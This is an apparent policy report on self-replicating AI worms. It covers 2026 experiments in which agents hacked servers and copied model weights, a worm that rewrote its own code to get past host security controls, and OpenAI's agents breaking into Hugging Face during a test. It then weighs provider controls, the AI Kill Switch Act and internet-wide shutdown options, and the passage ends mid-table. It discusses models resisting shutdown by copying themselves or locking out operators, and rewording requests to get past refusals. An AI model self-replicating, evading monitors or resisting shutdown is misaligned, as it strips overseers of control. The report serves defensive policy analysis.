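An AI worm that copied itself every hour, or even every few days, could spread very widely in the five months that the PlugX warrants covered. Three experiments in 2026 produced evidence on how fast such a worm could spread, which determines how quickly providers would have to act, and on what it would need from providers, which affects their chance of stopping it.

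### Copying a model from one server to another

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, told AI agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The best model with downloadable weights was Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%). It has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and ran on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The older but larger Qwen3.5-122B needed two GPUs and succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%).

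These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The larger model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and if those count as failures, its success rate falls to 7%. The higher figure is a better guide to the danger, because an attacker can reword the request or retrain the model to stop refusing.

Closed models did better, with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeding in 29 of 36 runs and GPT-5.4 in 12. They could not copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed copies of Qwen instead. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 2 of 36 runs.

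Most runs involved two simulated machines. In a longer demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in all, and then the researchers stopped the experiment. If each copy has a one-in-three chance of success, all three would succeed only about 4% of the time, so the demonstration shows that this kind of spread is possible but is weaker evidence that it is likely.

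The targets were also much easier to hack than most real servers. Each had one simple flaw and a stored password that gave access to the whole machine, and none had a firewall or intrusion detection. The researchers gave the agent the target's name and made sure the target had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding such servers on the open internet, which they did not test. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said it was too soon to panic, but one commentator, Casanova-Mazet, called the rapid improvement between model generations "genuinely new".

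### A worm that used its victims' processors

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that spread through a larger and more varied network. The researchers, from the University of Toronto and other institutions, built 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They released one copy of the worm and left it alone for a week, and repeated this 15 times. The worm used an unnamed open model from 2025 that fits on a single A100 GPU.

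On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine worked, but when one copy failed, others tried again. It also used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts. Installing older patches therefore protects a machine less than it would against an ordinary worm.

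Most of the copies did not have a model of their own. Five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, and copies on the others sent their questions to a model elsewhere. To save hardware, the researchers used their own pool of GPUs to answer all these questions, so the main runs did not test whether the worm could install its model on a victim's machine. In a separate test of this step, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

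Guan and colleagues conclude that removing any single point of control would not stop the worm, because if a machine that runs the model goes offline, the other copies switch to a different one. They are right that a model developer would have no account to suspend. But if the network's owner had disconnected all five GPU machines at once, the copies on the other 28 machines could not have chosen their next step unless a model outside the network was still responding to them.

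The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one flaw, could reach every other machine, and ran no antivirus software or firewall. The researchers did not try to hide the worm, and it left obvious traces. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), defenders can still block such a worm's routes by dividing the network, revoking credentials, isolating infected machines and patching flaws. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part in the study, called it a "wake-up call" and added that AI can also help defenders find and fix the flaws (Mogensen, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, 2026).

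The agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls on its host machine. The researchers had expected that no safeguard inside an infected machine would be reliable, so they put theirs out of the agent's reach, in the software underneath the virtual machines. A cloud company has the same kind of control over the machines it rents out, whereas a worm with administrator rights may be able to switch off an antivirus program on an infected laptop.

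### Small models on television boxes

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, warned that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap home devices. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, for about $55 apiece, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. No single box could hold Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, so they split it across all 15.

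The model ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, a 300-token reply takes about 13 minutes, and an agent may need hundreds of replies to break into one machine.

In another test, a model with nine billion parameters prepared eight of nine types of hardware to run a model. Its success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84% when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026).

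The researchers tested the whole process on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 was the only open model to complete it, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters (Sivesind 2026, *Alert*), and even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of 93 TV boxes. It was therefore far too big for the devices, and the models small enough to run on a group of TV boxes made too many mistakes to spread reliably. Anthropic's warning is based on a rough estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

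Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed and that the experiment still "failed to demonstrate the headline". The test machines let anyone in without a password, and Anthropic had told the agents to spread. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. It also notes that Anthropic itself had disclosed the main limits and called the result an upper bound on real-world success.

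The experiment's use of open machines is the less serious problem, because many real devices are also poorly protected. The Kimwolf botnet took over more than two million of them, mostly cheap TV boxes. The more serious problem is that the model directing the worm ran on a separate server throughout, because the imitation devices were too small to run it. Switching off that server would have stopped the worm, so the experiment did not test the claim that such a worm has no off switch.

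A worm on home devices would also be slow and weak. Anthropic estimated that preparing new devices would take 28 to 51 hours with the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma. Even a network as large as Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*). Renting 40 H100s costs $100 to $160 an hour at the prices that Air and colleagues give. An attacker who could afford that would not need two million TV boxes for computing power, though the boxes would be harder to shut down.

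### What each copy needs from a provider

GPUs are the strongest point of control over large models. The owner of a data centre can see when a GPU becomes busy and switch off the machine. But a hijacked GPU server may belong to a company that already runs AI models on it, so the extra work may not look suspicious.

**Weights** are large files, about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model, and each new machine that runs the model needs a copy. Some of Palisade's agents, most often those using Claude Opus 4.6, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face. Hugging Face could in principle refuse such a download if it recognized the infected machine. Usually, though, the agent copied the files from the machine it was already on, without involving Hugging Face.

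A carrier could slow such transfers. Under the cap of 10 megabits per second from the botnet example, 119 gigabytes would take about 26 hours. But a model with nine billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, would take one hour, which adds little to a process that already lasts more than a day. For home devices, detection may be more useful than throttling, because large transfers are routine between AI servers but unusual between two TV boxes. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest internet providers could look for these unusual transfers and quarantine the affected customers.

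**Accounts and payment** matter only if the agent rents its machines. A single A100 costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $730 to $1,460 a month, so a rogue agent without an income would soon lose its server. RepliBench, developed by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tests the skills an AI agent would need to replicate. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the best models in 2025 did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and stay there.

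A copy also needs **reachable addresses**. Most home routers block unrequested connections from outside, although Kimwolf got around this by spreading through residential proxy services. A model split across several homes would depend on the network even more, because the devices would have to exchange data for every token. If a carrier disconnected one device, the model would stop until another took over its part.

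### Identity checks for cloud customers

When an agent or a criminal tries to rent machines, the cloud company could ask for proof of identity first. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and would report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would also let the department restrict or ban accounts linked to particular people or countries.

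The public comment period closed in April 2024, but the department had not issued a final rule by late 2025. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, one signed by President Trump in 2021 on the criminal use of cloud services and one signed by President Biden in 2023 on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which weakened the basis for reporting AI training but left the 2021 order on customer identification in place.

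Like Android's developer verification, identity checks would make it harder to return after a ban. They would also let a provider find and close all the accounts of someone who rents 50 servers under five names. They would be an even bigger obstacle to a rogue agent, which has no passport and would have to deceive or pay someone who does. The models that Black and colleagues tested in 2025 struggled to pass such checks.

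However, criminals can buy stolen identities, set up a company to rent the machines, or use a provider outside American jurisdiction. Legitimate customers would also lose some privacy under the rule, and a student without the right documents might lose access to a service that costs a few dollars.

Identity checks don't catch stolen machines, because the person who passed the check is the victim. If a worm takes over a hospital's cloud server, the provider's records still list the hospital as a paying customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked from a container that belonged to a genuine customer of Modal. Verifying that customer's identity would not have kept the agents out, though it might have helped Modal reach the customer quickly once someone noticed the problem. All three of the 2026 experiments involved taking over other people's machines, so identity checks would do little against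 that kind of spread.

### How fast filters had to act in 2003

Researchers studied the speed of containment long before AI worms existed. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), David Moore and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, simulated the spread of Code Red, a worm that had infected about 360,000 web servers in 2001. In the simulation, each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses per second and infected any vulnerable server it found. The researchers varied how soon defenders reacted, how they blocked the worm, and which networks took part.

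One study compared two ways of blocking a worm. The first discarded all traffic from each infected machine's address, and the second discarded any traffic that contained the worm's code. If every network took part, defenders had to block an address within about 20 minutes of the machine's infection to keep the outbreak small. With content filters, they had longer, about two hours from the start of the outbreak, because a single filter works against every infected machine, including those that nobody has found yet.

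The 20-minute limit depends on how fast the worm tries addresses. A machine that tries ten per second tries 12,000 in 20 minutes. At the time, roughly one in 12,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion or so possible addresses belonged to a vulnerable server, so each infected machine would infect about one other before defenders blocked it. If they took longer, the outbreak would grow. A worm that tried addresses ten times as fast would leave them only two minutes.

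Moore and colleagues then ran the simulation on a map of the real internet, with only some networks installing filters. Filtering by many small networks did little good because the worm still spread everywhere else. Filtering by large carriers helped more because they also carry other networks' traffic, but roughly the 100 largest had to take part, and even then a much faster worm could spread along the remaining routes. The researchers concluded that neither the technology nor the cooperation for this existed.

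Several things have changed since then, not all of them in the defenders' favour:

- The experimental AI worms are slower. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy, and the Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of a small network. Faster chips and more efficient models will shorten these times.
- Content filters are weaker on carriers' networks, because most traffic is now encrypted and an AI worm can write a different attack for each target.
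- Cloud companies can act at the source. If a company disconnects an infected machine, the machine can no longer reach any network, so the company does not need the help of 100 carriers.
- Many devices now install updates automatically, which leaves fewer easy targets for a worm.

### What share of copies providers must remove

The 20-minute limit is an example of a more general threshold. Suppose that each copy of a worm makes *R* new copies if nobody intervenes. Suppose also that a share *c* of the machines it reaches belongs to providers that remove every copy before it can spread. Of the *R* new copies, *cR* are then harmless and *(1 − c)R* go on to spread. The outbreak shrinks if each copy leaves fewer than one that can spread:

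*(1 − c)R < 1*, which means *c > 1 − 1/R*

If *R* is 5, for example, the providers must cover more than 80% of the machines. With 90% coverage, 100 active copies shrink to 50 in the next generation and 25 in the one after. With 70% coverage, 100 copies grow to 150 and then 225.

In practice, a copy may spread before the provider finds it. Let *f* be the fraction of its *R* new copies that it makes before removal. The condition then becomes:

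*c > (1 − 1/R) / (1 − f)*

| New copies per copy (*R*) | Coverage needed if removal comes before any spread | After 5% of the new copies | After 15% | After 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% | 53% | 59% | 67% |
| 5 | More than 80% | 84% | 94% | Impossible |
| 10 | More than 90% | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that the outbreak would grow even if the providers covered every machine. For a copy that would otherwise spread at a steady rate for ten days, the three delays are 12, 36 and 60 hours. If *R* is 10, such a copy makes one new copy a day, which is about as fast as Anthropic estimates a worm on home devices could spread. To stop that outbreak from growing, providers covering 95% of the devices would have to remove each copy within about half a day.

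A worm as fast as Palisade's agents would be much harder to contain. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one copy an hour, a worm could make 240 copies in that time, and providers that removed copies immediately would have to cover more than 99.6% of the machines to contain it. This assumes that every attempt succeeds and that the worm never runs out of targets. But there are few exposed servers with suitable GPUs, so it would probably run short of targets long before it reached that rate.

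The formula also assumes that the worm chooses targets at random, but real worms often attack nearby machines first. If a careless hosting company's servers mostly infect one another, the worm can keep growing there even when careful companies own 90% of all machines. Its servers would then be a permanent source of new attacks on everyone else.

Even so, the threshold gives a rough idea of what the largest firms could do alone. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together take 61% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure. If they also owned 61% of the machines a worm could use, and removed every copy immediately, they could contain it only if *R* were below about 2.6. For a worm with an *R* of 5, they would need help from companies that own about half of the remaining machines.

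Coverage is much lower for uncertified TV boxes, which Google cannot clean. Carriers would have to do most of the work by isolating infected homes within hours. If they could not, the last resort would be a wider network shutdown.

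## Ordering a shutdown: the AI Kill Switch Act, wider proposals and the cost seen in outages

Providers are unlikely to cut off a whole region's network on their own initiative, so a public official would probably have to order it. In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives proposed a much narrower power, to order an AI company to shut down its own model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

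The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to maintain a working way to stop their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a company to use it, but only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The U.S. House of Representatives recorded it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* linked the bill to that attack, but the drafters had a full text by July 13, before the attack became public. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

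The bill applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others as a hosted service and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to require these companies to be able to stop a model's output, end all access to the model, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or going back to an earlier version.

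Any of four events would allow an order:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights. The bill's term for this is a "loss-of-control scenario".

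The definition sets a minimum only for deaths and economic damage, so an agent that hid one harmless command from a monitor would also meet it. However, the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

The company would have 15 days after learning of such an event to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. That is useful for an investigation but far too slow to contain an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. The bill would not require anyone to warn the victim or the other companies whose machines the AI had used.

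A company that received an order would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, and tell users what to expect. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, so a company just above the revenue threshold could lose about a year's revenue in 25 days.

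None of the four events counts if it happens during structured testing, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that it was exempt. CISA could have replied that breaking into another company is not part of any structured test. The wording allows both readings, which is a serious gap because developers often test their most dangerous models before anyone else can use them.

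### Which firms the bill reaches

The bill does not mention cloud companies, CDNs, carriers or operating-system makers. It would apply to them only if they also sold access to a large AI model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell such access, including to some models that other companies developed, so the department could probably order them to stop running one of those models.

The AI Kill Switch Act could not be used to order cloud providers to disconnect a rented machine on which a customer runs downloaded weights, because an order can go only to the covered company responsible for the AI. It also would not cover a null route at Lumen, a filter rule at Cloudflare or an app removal by Google Play Protect. CISA would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year and could perhaps extend them to smaller AI providers, but extending them to a carrier that neither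 makes nor runs AI would be much harder. A wartime provision of American communications law lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, but no court has decided whether that covers the internet.

The bill therefore fits a rogue agent on a hosted model much better than a criminal's agent. In the October 2026 campaign against e-commerce sites, the agents pursued a goal their operator had chosen, so the campaign might not have counted as an incident unless the damage reached $100 million. The required ability to suspend accounts would still have been useful, but AI companies already have it.

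A capable model may also resist being switched off by copying itself or disabling the switch, according to Semafor. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. A switch on those servers would be useless. OpenAI's internal halt system avoids part of this problem because it works in the software that runs the model, which the model should not be able to access. The owner of the building can also cut the power, but neither method would stop a copy that had already moved to other servers.

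### The order that took two models offline

On June 12, a month before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government let a small group of vetted users back into Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

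The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could make a cyberweapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

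The department apparently relied on export law, which in AI it had mostly used to control chip sales. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this use as unprecedented. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible, especially for model weights, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. He also objected that the department had acted without a published standard.

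CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders, who also lost access to the models. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the security concern may have been legitimate and rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately using a switch against its allies. Even so, the order could still have been too broad.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorized this order, because a jailbreak found by a tester is not one of the four events that would trigger its powers. But the bill would not stop the Commerce Department from using export law again. The episode showed that a cooperative company can take a hosted model offline within hours.

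### Finding the hardware and closing a data centre

If a developer cannot stop an AI system, someone has to find the machines it is running on. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest methods that include tracing it through its internet address. They consider shutdown fairly straightforward if the AI is running in a few data centres. If it has spread to home computers or a botnet, finding every copy could be "very difficult or effectively impossible", and it is unclear whether any shutdown would work.

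Their ratings of the available technology follow the same pattern. They see no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres or controlling chips at that level. They give the lowest rating, for methods without a working prototype, to chips that securely report their own location and to controls on home computers. The ratings do not account for politics, and an inspection that is technically easy may still need another government's permission.

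An internet address may also lead investigators to the wrong place. In July 2026, it would have led them to Modal's container or a tunnel provider, and switching off the hardware there would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

Even closing the right data centre may leave copies of the model elsewhere. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training produces many copies, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a company has deleted them all.

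*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts possible responses into three classes by how disruptive they are. It focuses on catastrophic incidents, in which regaining control would be extremely costly.

- **Class 0** measures affect one data centre at most, for example by isolating a system.
- **Class 1** measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by closing a cloud region or disconnecting part of a network.
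- **Class 2** measures shut down essential services such as electricity over a wide area. Gruetzemacher expects that this could harm billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical care.

He recommends different procedures for accidents and for an AI working against its operators. Several AI systems may accidentally trigger one another faster than people can react, as trading programs sometimes do. Automatic circuit breakers suit that case because they separate the systems temporarily and are easy to reset. Against a hostile AI, officials should escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone. Otherwise, copies hidden on home devices could start again when the network comes back.

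Gruetzemacher thinks companies could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty. He generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

His rule for moving to a more severe class is that the incident should threaten roughly as much damage as the response would cause. That is too low a bar when officials are unsure of the facts. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *e* is the share of the remaining damage that a shutdown would prevent, *D* is that remaining damage, and *S* is the damage from the shutdown. The shutdown is worth ordering only if

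*p × e × D > S*

If the alarm has a 50% chance of being real and the shutdown would prevent 60% of the damage, then *D* must be more than 3.3 times *S*. *S* may be small enough for officials to close one data centre on weak evidence, but for a national network *S* is enormous and *e* is largely guesswork.

### Disconnecting the internet

The most detailed study of the extreme options is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), by Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organization. Vermeer assumes that an AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He considers only options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone, three of which would disrupt the internet.

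The internet has no central switch. Networks announce which addresses they can reach, and traffic follows those announcements. If the largest carriers all withdrew theirs, most of the internet would become unreachable. Other options are to shut down the root servers, the top level of the domain name system, which direct lookups to registries such as Verisign, or to disconnect undersea cables and exchange points, the buildings where many networks connect.

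| Method | What the US would need to control | Main obstacles | Vermeer's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw routes | Nearly all of the largest carriers at once | Most are probably based abroad; monitoring systems may reverse the change | Very difficult, perhaps feasible for a time |
| Shut down the root servers | 12 organizations, nine of them based in the US | Nearly 2,000 copies of the servers; stored answers keep many lookups working for about a day | Probably the more tractable option |
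| Disconnect exchange points and cables | Over 1,000 exchange points and 600 existing or planned cables | Private links and satellites | A complete cut is infeasible; closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key cables would probably disrupt most traffic |

Each method could fail against a capable AI, which could set up routes through smaller networks or save numeric addresses in advance to avoid needing domain names. Vermeer notes that domain names exist to help people, so software may need them less. None of these methods would remove the AI from any machine, so people would still have to find and delete it, and organize that work without the internet.

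Vermeer also examines setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. A metal building can reduce the pulse tenfold, so a data centre might survive while the electricity grid around it failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. He concludes that this may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to a data centre or a region would probably be better if officials knew where the AI was.

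His last option is software that spreads from machine to machine, as the AI does. One version would use up the computing power that the AI needs, and another would find the AI and delete it. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. The deletion software might need as much independence as the AI it targeted, and its makers could lose control of it too. Governments could give it an advantage by running it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

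Vermeer doubts that any of these tools would be reliable. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, because coordinated local action could do less harm than one country's attempt to stop everything.

### What three accidental outages cost

Gruetzemacher argues that a wide shutdown would be very costly but does not measure the cost. Accidental failures at Amazon and Cloudflare in late 2025 provide some real figures, though for much smaller disruptions. The companies' own reports give the causes and times.

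| Outage | Cause | Duration | How much it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 20, 2025 | A timing error erased the address record of a database service | Almost 3 hours for the database; about 14.5 hours until most services recovered | One cloud region, in northern Virginia; Amazon gave no share of traffic |
| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | A database change doubled the size of a file for detecting bots, and software that read the file failed | About 3 hours for most traffic; nearly 6 in all | Most of its core traffic; Cloudflare gave no percentage |
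| Cloudflare, December 5, 2025 | An emergency change to its filters triggered an old bug | About 25 minutes | Customers with 28% of its web traffic |

Amazon's outage shows why turning a system back on can take longer than turning it off. Many of Amazon's other services depended on the database, including the one that starts new virtual machines. When the database returned, that service had such a large backlog that it could not catch up. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this and had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. A deliberate shutdown of a cloud region could cause the same kind of backlog in many services at once.

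The December outage at Cloudflare began when engineers tried to protect customers from a severe flaw in the website-building tool React. They needed their filters to read more of each request, but an internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they switched the tool off. They sent the command through a system that reaches all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, without trying it on a few first. On older servers, the command exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and every request from the affected customers' visitors returned an error. Cloudflare calls this kind of command a "killswitch" and had never before used one on that type of rule.

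A single bad emergency command can do more damage than a long period of small errors. At Cloudflare's average of 81 million requests per second in 2025, 28% of traffic for 25 minutes is about 34 billion requests. A filter that inspected all of Cloudflare's traffic and wrongly blocked one legitimate request in 100,000 would take about 16 months to block that many.

### Why an outage is not a test of containment

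These figures show how many people depend on a provider, but not that an attack would have stopped. Amazon reported that virtual machines already running before its outage stayed healthy throughout. An AI agent on one of them could have continued, although it might have lost services it relied on. But a defender would have had to wait hours to start a clean replacement for an infected machine.

Cloudflare's outages interrupted all traffic through its network, including attacks, but did not stop attacks sent directly to a website's server. KrebsOnSecurity reported in November 2025 that some customers had temporarily moved their sites off Cloudflare to get them back online. Those sites lost the filtering they normally relied on, which may have made them easier to attack.

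A planned shutdown could be more selective than an accidental one. Amazon could disconnect one customer's machines and leave the database running, and Cloudflare could block one group of addresses. The outages are good evidence of the disruption caused by switching off a large shared service, but poor evidence of the effects of these narrower measures.

### What defenders lose in a wide shutdown

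Outages also affect defenders, who use the same internet services as everyone else. During Amazon's outage, some customers could not sign in to manage their cloud accounts, and for almost three hours they had trouble opening support cases. In November 2025, most of Cloudflare's customers could not log in to its control panel because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that had failed. A locked-out company under attack would have been unable to change its own filters.

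Facebook had worse trouble in October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command disconnected its data centres and its network withdrew the routes to its domain-name servers. This was a small, accidental version of Vermeer's first option. Facebook's internal tools also failed, so engineers had to travel to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down. The company was largely offline for about six hours.

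A wide shutdown would also stop repairs from reaching computers, a problem many owners of crashed machines faced after the CrowdStrike failure in 2024. In a network shutdown, working machines would miss updates too, including any update that removed the rogue AI.

Certificate revocation would also become less reliable. Many programs accept a certificate if they cannot reach the service that lists revoked ones, because they would otherwise stop working whenever that service had a fault. An infected machine could therefore keep using a revoked certificate on its local network. Shutting down the domain name system would put defenders at a particular disadvantage, because antivirus software usually finds its update server by name, while an AI could have saved the numeric addresses it needed.

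A shutdown would also make it harder for people to talk to each other, because many office telephones, most messaging services and the video calls that responders rely on run over the internet. The Conficker Working Group struggled to reach more than 100 national registries even with working email. Before ordering a shutdown, officials would need radios or separate phone lines, printed contact lists, and copies of repair tools that people could carry to each site.

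### The case for preparing shutdown powers

The strongest argument for preparing a shutdown system in advance is that improvising takes too long. OpenAI's effort to shut down its own models in July took nine days, and a legal duty to maintain and test a shutdown system would have made that delay less likely. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as applying to systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Even a few days may be too long to shut down such systems.

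Barnett adds that the chance to act may disappear, because a government can restrict a model on a few monitored clusters but cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied. He sees no clear signal that would warn officials before that point, so he recommends preparing early. His argument supports better control of hardware and weights more than it supports a switch to shut down the internet, which might be used too late.

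The June order is another reason to write a law, because in an emergency governments will use whatever powers they have, even ones legislators designed for something else. A statute could at least define the emergency, require evidence and give the company a quick appeal. Days before Anthropic received the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

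### Abuse, error and capture of the switch

The same order shows how a shutdown power might be abused. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restrictions. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. Without a published standard, outsiders had no good way to rule out a political motive, though none of this proves one.

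The AI Kill Switch Act has some safeguards against this. The response must be proportionate, and the department must report each order to Congress. But no judge or independent expert has to approve an order beforehand, and the department that issued it hears the first appeal. Orders also have no expiry date. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes lawmakers for leaving it unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The bill is reasonably clear on the first two points for hosted models, but its broad definition of an incident leaves the third mostly to the department.

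Officials can also make honest mistakes, such as acting on a false alarm or stopping a model that a hospital or power company needs. The bill would have CISA consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems when it writes its rules. That is sensible, but a backup helps only if the customer has already tested it. A company could test its backup by moving a small share of its users to an older model for an hour.

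An attacker might also trigger a shutdown. Someone who stole an official's credentials or forged an order could turn off a model that defenders were using, just before attacking the companies they protect. An attacker might also fake evidence of a rogue AI to trick officials into issuing a genuine order. The attack on the update system of the antivirus maker eScan in January 2026 shows that criminals target such trusted channels.

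Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect the AI if the shutdown mechanism fails, and OpenAI's halt system already works this way for its research jobs. This prevents a rogue agent from escaping shutdown by damaging the switch, but it also lets an attacker cause a shutdown by breaking the switch instead of forging an order. Losing a few hours of work on a research job is a minor harm, but shutting down a model that hospitals use, or a carrier's whole network, whenever the switch fails could cause the disaster that the attacker wanted.

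A power to stop one company's model or close one data centre is easier to justify than a power over whole networks, because a mistake would harm fewer people and engineers could test the procedure regularly. The law could require two officials in separate agencies to approve each order, and the company could confirm that it was genuine through a channel agreed in advance. An order that expired after 48 hours unless a judge renewed it would limit the damage from a forgery or a false alarm. If the AI were dangerous, officials would have those two days to collect evidence for a longer shutdown.

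## What coordination would require: the cases compared

A shutdown order applies to one company, but most attacks depend on infrastructure from several. The table compares what providers did in the eight cases, how quickly and on what authority. Times run from the first recorded sign of trouble, even if nobody understood it then.

| Case | Control point used | Who acted | First sign to action | Legal basis | Effect | Harm to bystanders | How the attacker could adapt |
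|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face intrusion | Stolen credentials; the model | Hugging Face, OpenAI | 2 days at Hugging Face; 16 from OpenAI's first alert | Each firm's control of its own systems | Agents lost access; last model off on July 29 | Users needed new tokens | New tunnels, other leaked logins |
| AI agents at government websites | CDN filter; developer's notices | Cloudflare, OpenAI | Immediate for the filter; nearly 12 weeks for the first notice | Website's contract with its CDN | Two attempts blocked | None reported | Unprotected servers, intermediaries |
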